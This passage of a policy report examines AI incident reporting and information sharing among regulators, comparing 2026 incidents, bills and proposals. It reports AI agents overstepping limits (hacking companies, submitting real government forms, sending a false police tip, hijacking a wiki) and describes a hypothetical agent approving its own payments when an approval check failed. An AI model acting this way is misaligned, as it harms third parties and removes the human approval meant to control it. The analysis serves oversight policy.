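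Reports disagree about whether OpenAI told the AI Office about another incident, in which its agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board for two months, producing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it had arrived. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report the incident.

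Both outlets appear to rely on the same remarks, in which Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box". One of them may have misunderstood which incident he meant. Even if a report exists, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the Commission received it before the news broke.

### Anthropic's visa forms and false police tip

The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October began with a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and that the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, but it is unclear how long the company had known.

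The dates are clearer for a false tip about a homicide that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police within about two weeks, in early October. Police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it, most of which had passed before Anthropic knew what its model had done.

In both cases an authority had some of the evidence from the start. The State Department had the forms and the police had the tip, but presumably neither could tell that an AI model had sent them, so neither could have warned other authorities about an AI incident. Only Anthropic was in a position to recognise what had happened, and it was slow to do so.

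### Missing reports and secret ones

The table sets out what is publicly known about each case. An exchange may have taken place even where nobody has reported one.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Authorities told | Legal duty to report | Known exchange between authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July | AI Office in July; unnamed law enforcement and other authorities | EU: disputed. California: no | None |
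| Medicare portal | June | Services Australia, 10 September | No clear duty | Services Australia told the Signals Directorate on 15 September; other Australian bodies heard by 19 September |
| RubyGems | May | AI Office aware by September, without a formal report | EU: unclear | None |
| German wiki | Spring | AI Office, according to one of two conflicting accounts | EU: unclear | None |
| Visa applications | May and August | US government, by October | No clear US duty | None |
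| False police tip | July | Philadelphia police, early October | No clear US duty | None |

These cases support the view that missing reporting duties did more harm than secrecy between supervisors. No authority in these cases is known to have held a warning that the law stopped it from sharing. In several, either the affected organisation or the relevant authority had not heard from the developer. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators and disclosures by AI companies and their victims, even though several jurisdictions already have reporting rules.

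But a reporting duty would have shortened some of these delays only in part, because the deadline would have run from the date the company discovered the incident. Suppose OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August. If Australia had applied California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before the actual email. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before the email. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. If Australia had also copied either state's definition of an incident, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the breach, because it injured nobody.

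The European cases suggest that a vaguely worded reporting duty leaves companies with much of the decision about what to report. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, its most serious known incident at the time, but did not formally report the RubyGems one. Euractiv infers that the company may read "serious incident" narrowly. That would be lawful if the narrow reading is correct, and OpenAI has little reason to adopt a broader one until the Commission or a court settles what the term means.

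Voluntary rules have a similar weakness. In September OpenAI promised to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. The Medicare breach was such a case, so the slowest timetable may apply when somebody outside the company most needs a warning. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but has not promised to.

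The evidence that supervisors withheld information is much weaker than the evidence that companies did not report it. These authorities received little information, so they had little to withhold. Journalists can also discover that a company told nobody more easily than that one authority kept a confidential file from another. The AI Office has not published OpenAI's report on Hugging Face or said which national authorities, if any, have seen it. It is also unclear whether Google told any authority when its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public almost two months later, and only when The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

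California exempts incident reports from public records requests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state must publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but it does not have to disclose in them whether officials passed a report to anyone else.

Australia's documents are more informative, but they come from the Australian side, so they could show that a foreign authority sent a warning but not that one withheld a warning. After BCCI collapsed, investigators in London and Washington questioned supervisors and read their files to establish who had known what. No inquiry with comparable access to several authorities has yet examined the AI incidents.

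## Proposals for sharing AI incident reports between authorities

Authorities received few reports about the AI incidents of 2026, so they had few to share. The proposals now under discussion are therefore meant to increase the number of reports as well as to help authorities share them.

### Getting more reports

In its September 2026 brief, the think tank GovAI made seven recommendations:

1. Developers should have to report near misses.
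2. They should also have to report incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. It should be easier to work out whose agent did something.
5. The law should specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Governments should try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.
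7. Developers should have to plan how to fix failures, someone should check that they do it, and the whole industry should hear the lessons.

The second recommendation would fill the gap that probably kept some of OpenAI's incidents outside the scope of the law in Europe and California. The fourth would help authorities such as the Philadelphia police trace a false tip to the model that sent it. EU law does not require developers to share lessons routinely, so one company can repeat a mistake that another has already reported. None of the seven recommendations is specifically about sharing between authorities, but they would affect how much information authorities have to share.

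Deciding which near misses are worth reporting is hard. A developer that runs thousands of agents might block hundreds of forbidden commands a day, and nobody would read that many reports. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would count a near miss only if serious harm was reasonably likely and luck, or somebody outside the company, prevented it. Harm prevented by the developer's own safeguards would not count. This limits the number of reports, but it also excludes cases where a safeguard only just worked, which other developers would want to know about. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring reports of many attempts, such as a model trying to evade oversight or get unauthorised access, whether or not they succeed.

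Senator Mark Warner's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), defines a safety incident more broadly, as any event that materially increases the risk of AI endangering life, health, property or the environment. Such a broad definition is workable because reporting under the bill would be voluntary.

### A gateway in statute

The most direct way to remove a confidentiality barrier is to pass a law that names AI authorities as permitted recipients. The ECB asked EU legislators for a provision like this but did not get it. In Britain, the Treasury could probably solve much of the problem that section 348 creates by adding the AI Security Institute to the schedules of the Disclosure Regulations, although the institute's lack of statutory functions would complicate the drafting.

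Under Moran's bill, a developer would have seven days to report to the Commerce Secretary, who could share the report with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Because Congress itself would grant this power, the disclosure should count as "authorized by law" under the Trade Secrets Act. The bill's limits on how the government may use a report would bind each agency that receives it. The bill also covers information about a model's capabilities, including hacking abilities that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, so the developer of a model like Mythos might well have had to file a report.

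However, the gateway only allows sharing between federal agencies. The bill takes its definition of "agency" from the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers authorities of the United States but not those of states or foreign countries. Sharing must also be "consistent with applicable law", which could leave cautious lawyers unsure whether the Trade Secrets Act still prohibits it. Adding a sentence to the bill that overrides that Act would remove this doubt.

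The version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the incident reports that developers send to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill does not include California's requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury, so it might have covered the Medicare breach if the model was large enough. But only staff with a specific need to know could see a report, and the reporting provisions do not mention the FDA or any other federal regulator as a recipient. An official could argue that a regulator of infusion pumps needs to know about an agent that tampers with them, but it would be better if the bill said so.

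| Bill | Who gets the report | Deadline | Gateway to other authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Secretary | 7 days | Other federal agencies |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours | State attorneys general who opt in |
| Secure AI Development Act | NIST | Voluntary | None known, but there would be a public database |
| SAFE AI Act | Not announced | Not announced | None announced |
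| MONITOR Act | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from imposing new duties to report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would then have depended on the federal government for their information. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that neither the revised version nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws.

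The rival bills are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the bipartisan SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act would require incident reporting, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office. The announcement does not specify who could see the reports, and Hashim and colleagues do not mention a gateway in any of the three bills. None of these bills is known to let an American authority send a developer's confidential report to Britain or the EU.

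Even a well-drafted gateway leaves officials free not to share information. The FDA took five years to certify the EU bodies after Congress let it share trade secrets with them. Legislators could require authorities to pass on a short list of basic facts and leave the rest to their judgement, as European medicines law already does.

### One form and one place to send it

Authorities also need reports they can compare. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of reporting in nine safety-critical industries, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The study counts both events that caused harm and events that could have as incidents.

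The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover details such as the harm, its severity, the people affected and the AI system involved. Two months later, the Financial Stability Board published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) for outages, cyberattacks and other operational failures at financial firms. Authorities can adopt all or part of FIRE, which provides common definitions and a machine-readable format. A bank could describe a faulty payment agent in FIRE's terms, but an AI authority would also want to know the model's version and the agent's permissions.

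Neither framework creates a right to share information. Both also let each country decide what firms must report, and a shared form helps California compare reports only if it receives them.

The EU has proposed going further, with a single entry point through which an organisation could satisfy several reporting laws at once. These include laws on data protection, cybersecurity, electronic identification, critical infrastructure and the digital resilience of financial firms. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) commented on the plan in opinion CON/2026/9 of 10 March, which is separate from its opinion on the AI Act. The ECB supports the principle of "report once, share many" and strongly supports information-sharing among authorities. One data breach in a system that it runs jointly with the national central banks could otherwise produce up to 22 nearly identical notifications.

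But the ECB wants financial firms' reports under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) left out, for three reasons:

- a bank would still have to fill in a different form for each law, so a single portal would save it little work
- a DORA report can trigger crisis procedures, and a new system in the middle could delay it or fail
- banks and supervisors have only just paid for the DORA system, which has applied since January 2025

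The first objection is an argument for merging the forms, which the ECB also recommends. The second is more serious because a portal that broke down during a large cyberattack would cut off every authority from reports just when they all need them. Reporting directly to the main supervisor, with automatic copies to the others, would avoid most of that risk. The ECB's list of laws does not include the AI Act, so the bank with the payment agent might still have to report separately to its AI supervisor.

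Others have suggested national collection points. In 2024 Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a pilot database in the government department that houses the AI Security Institute. It could eventually have collected reports from all British regulators, though the FCA would still have needed a gateway to contribute its own. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a voluntary federal hub modelled on those for cybersecurity. Warner's bill would have NIST accept reports from companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society groups, and give all reports about the same event a single number. This would help when a developer and its victim report the same break-in without knowing about each other, as OpenAI and Hugging Face might have done in July.

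### Dividing a record into tiers

An authority can share part of a file instead of withholding all of it. For example, medical device regulators run an exchange through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum to alert each other to serious problems that may affect patients elsewhere. Only regulators that have accepted secrecy terms receive confidential details, while the others receive information suitable for public release.

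The British bank's forty unauthorised payments show how this might work for AI. Suppose the agent needed a manager's approval for each payment, but when the approval system stopped responding, the agent itself wrote "approved" in the record and carried on. A hospital's agent that needs a doctor's approval to order medicines could fail in the same way.

| Part of the record | What it contains | Who gets it | What they can do |
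|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | An agent at a financial firm approved its own payments when the approval system failed. Firms should stop agents from editing approval records. | Everyone | A hospital can check its agent's permissions the same day |
| Common fields | Incident number, developer, model and version, dates, type of task, type of failure, severity, how the bank noticed, whether a repair exists, a contact at the FCA | All AI authorities that accept basic secrecy terms | The AI Office can search for similar failures and question the developer |
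| Restricted detail | The agent's instructions and logs, the exact conditions that cause the failure, the developer's safety settings | Testers and the supervisors responsible for the model, under strict secrecy terms | The AI Security Institute can reproduce the fault and check whether the repair works |

The names of individuals would stay with the FCA, and so would the bank's name, unless another supervisor had to contact the bank.

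The FCA could publish the summary today, but under section 348 it would need consent or a gateway to send the common fields, because they name the developer and its model. Those fields would also provide most of the benefit. If the Spanish authority had a report of a hospital agent that approved its own orders, and that report named the same version of the same model as the FCA's, the authorities would have evidence that two apparently unrelated accidents came from one fault, without either needing to see the developer's instructions to the agent.

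Dividing the record does not change the law that protects the restricted part, which remains the hardest to share. An authority might also mark too much as restricted, from caution or to protect a local company. The best protection against that is to define the common fields in law, as EMA's access policy does for side-effect reports, so that no official can move the model's name into the restricted part. If nobody wanted to send a copy of that part, the testers could read it at the FCA's offices.

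### A pool without names

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the authority that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. Its analysts read each report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System and may phone the person who wrote it. They then remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the writer, and add the rest to a public database. They also send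 alerts about urgent hazards.

The FAA normally waives its penalty if a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The reporting system has received more than two million reports. The AI Incident Database, which collects public accounts of harm from AI, credits much of aviation's safety record to the systematic study of such reports, although it acknowledges that AI differs from aviation in important ways.

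A similar pool for AI would get round most secrecy rules, because a report that identifies nobody is usually not confidential. It would also reassure companies that fear punishment. NIST is an obvious candidate to run it in the United States, since it writes standards and tests models by agreement. That could change under the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would let NIST's testing centre set limits on how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. Companies would then have the same reason to be wary of the centre that pilots had to be wary of the FAA. (On the other hand, the centre would find it easier to qualify as a "regulatory" authority under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, and so to receive confidential reports from Europe.)

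Removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity, because very few companies develop the most advanced models. If there were twelve, four yes-or-no facts could be enough to identify one, because four such facts have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. Identifying one of 500,000 pilots would take at least 19. Real facts don't divide companies so evenly, but a single striking one may be enough. For example, anyone who read the news in September could have identified the company in a report about agents posting on a German wiki.

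NASA can delete a pilot's name and airline from an incident report and still have a useful account of a confusing approach to an airport. If a shared pool of AI incident reports leaves out everything that could identify the developer, it loses the model's name, its version and often the description of how the agent behaved, so other authorities can't tell whether the same model is running in their own hospitals.

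Anonymity would work much better for individual engineers and the thousands of banks, hospitals and other businesses that use AI than for the developers. The pool could report that a payment agent had approved its own payments at a bank, naming the model but not the bank. Developers would be identifiable anyway, so it makes more sense to protect what they report than to withhold their names.

### A college for each developer

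Supervisory colleges bring together a bank's home and host supervisors. A similar college for OpenAI might include the US Commerce Department, the AI offices of California and New York, the EU's AI Office, and authorities from Britain and Australia. Its members would agree in advance what counts as a serious event, whom to call and what to send. No government seems to have formally proposed such a college.

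Under this proposal, OpenAI could have telephoned a named official in Canberra about the Medicare breach instead of writing to a public inbox. Members could also compare the reports a developer sent to different countries and notice any inconsistencies.

But a college does not lift secrecy by itself, because Article 78 and the Trade Secrets Act would still apply. The AI Office would probably have to leave out the British institute. Until governments fix this, members could discuss public information, anonymised summaries and whatever the developer agreed to share.

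Most of the leading Western developers also have the same home supervisor. If the United States chaired all their colleges, it could delay or soften bad news about companies it regards as national assets. The White House has already tried to put British testers behind American ones. A rotating chair would help a little, but requiring the developer to send its incident reports to every member at the same time would help more, because no one country could then hold them back.

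### What developers tell each other

Developers already have a channel of their own. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), its members have agreed to exchange three kinds of information:

- flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security
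- attempts to get unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale

The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer could use it to warn competitors within hours about a new way of bypassing safeguards, without waiting for a government to find a legal gateway for sharing the information. The warning matters because competitors are often the only ones who can fix the same flaw in their own models.

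The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* recommends getting timely information to "the right sets of actors". But nothing public seems to show that authorities see what the Forum's members exchange, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how members use their information-sharing agreement. It is also unclear whether anyone used it during the incidents of 2026. The organisations that AI agents break into, such as a software registry or a health department, are not part of the exchange.

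A supervisor may be able to obtain this information anyway. The AI Office can demand documents from a single forum member that sells models in Europe, and might learn from them what several other members had disclosed. Such demands would be lawful, but if they were frequent, members would probably write less down. It would be better to require the forum to send authorities a regular summary of the flaws its members had told each other about, without the details needed to exploit them. GovAI's recommendation that lessons be shared with the whole industry could cover companies outside the forum.

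### Leaks, lawsuits and rivals

All these designs put sensitive information in more places. Instructions for reproducing a fault are the most dangerous, so they belong in the restricted part of a record. But a thief could also learn from the common fields which model approves its own payments. People who find a software fault usually tell only the maker until a repair is ready. This works less well for an AI agent already ordering medicines in a hospital, because a hospital that knows about the fault can protect itself at once by removing one of the agent's permissions. Authorities should therefore get the common fields immediately, while the public can wait for the model's name until the developer has fixed the fault.

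Companies worry at least as much about lawsuits, and Hoefer notes that the federal guidance of October 2026 asks them for root-cause analyses and after-action reports. Moran's bill offers the strongest protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that sent it, or demand it in a lawsuit. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate or punish the developer, except for breaking the reporting rules. Agencies could still act on a report to prevent harm, and victims could still sue using evidence from other sources.

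This protection probably goes too far. An investigator who has read a candid report can't forget it, and would have to work hard to show that each fact came from somewhere else. Unlike the waiver for pilots, the protection also has no exception for crimes or for incidents that injure people. A developer that recklessly deployed an agent in a hospital would get the same treatment as one that reported a near miss. A narrower safe harbour, for near misses and for accidents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, would keep most of the benefit. GovAI's suggestion of a trial run is sensible, because nobody knows how many more reports such protection would bring in.

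The protection also has to account for who receives the reports. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who opted in to receive reports could also sue the developer for breaking the Act's transparency and reporting rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The reporting provisions contain no promise like Moran's. A company's lawyers would therefore review a report very carefully before sending it to as many as fifty attorneys general who could sue.

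Fines can force a company to file a report, but they are less good at making it informative. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* supports legal safe harbours and also suggests a financial incentive, in which developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. Good faith would be difficult to judge when the most important omissions are the ones nobody knows about. Independent investigations would help, since a company is more likely to be frank if it expects someone to check its logs.

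Rivalry between states is the hardest objection to answer. A government may hide a fault in its leading company's model, as Iceland's authorities kept quiet about their banks. It may also use another country's reports to attack that country's systems or to help its own developers catch up. Secrecy terms offer little protection against a hostile intelligence service, so governments will probably share the restricted details only with allies. A rival could still receive the public summary and perhaps a warning that a particular model needs fixing. Sharing these would do the sender little harm, especially if companies in both countries use the model.

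Among allies, the larger risk is that one will withhold information. Having companies report directly to several authorities reduces that risk, but a country can demand reports only from companies over which it has some power. The EU has that power because developers want to sell there. Smaller countries may have to negotiate to receive the reports, or rely on a larger ally to pass warnings on.
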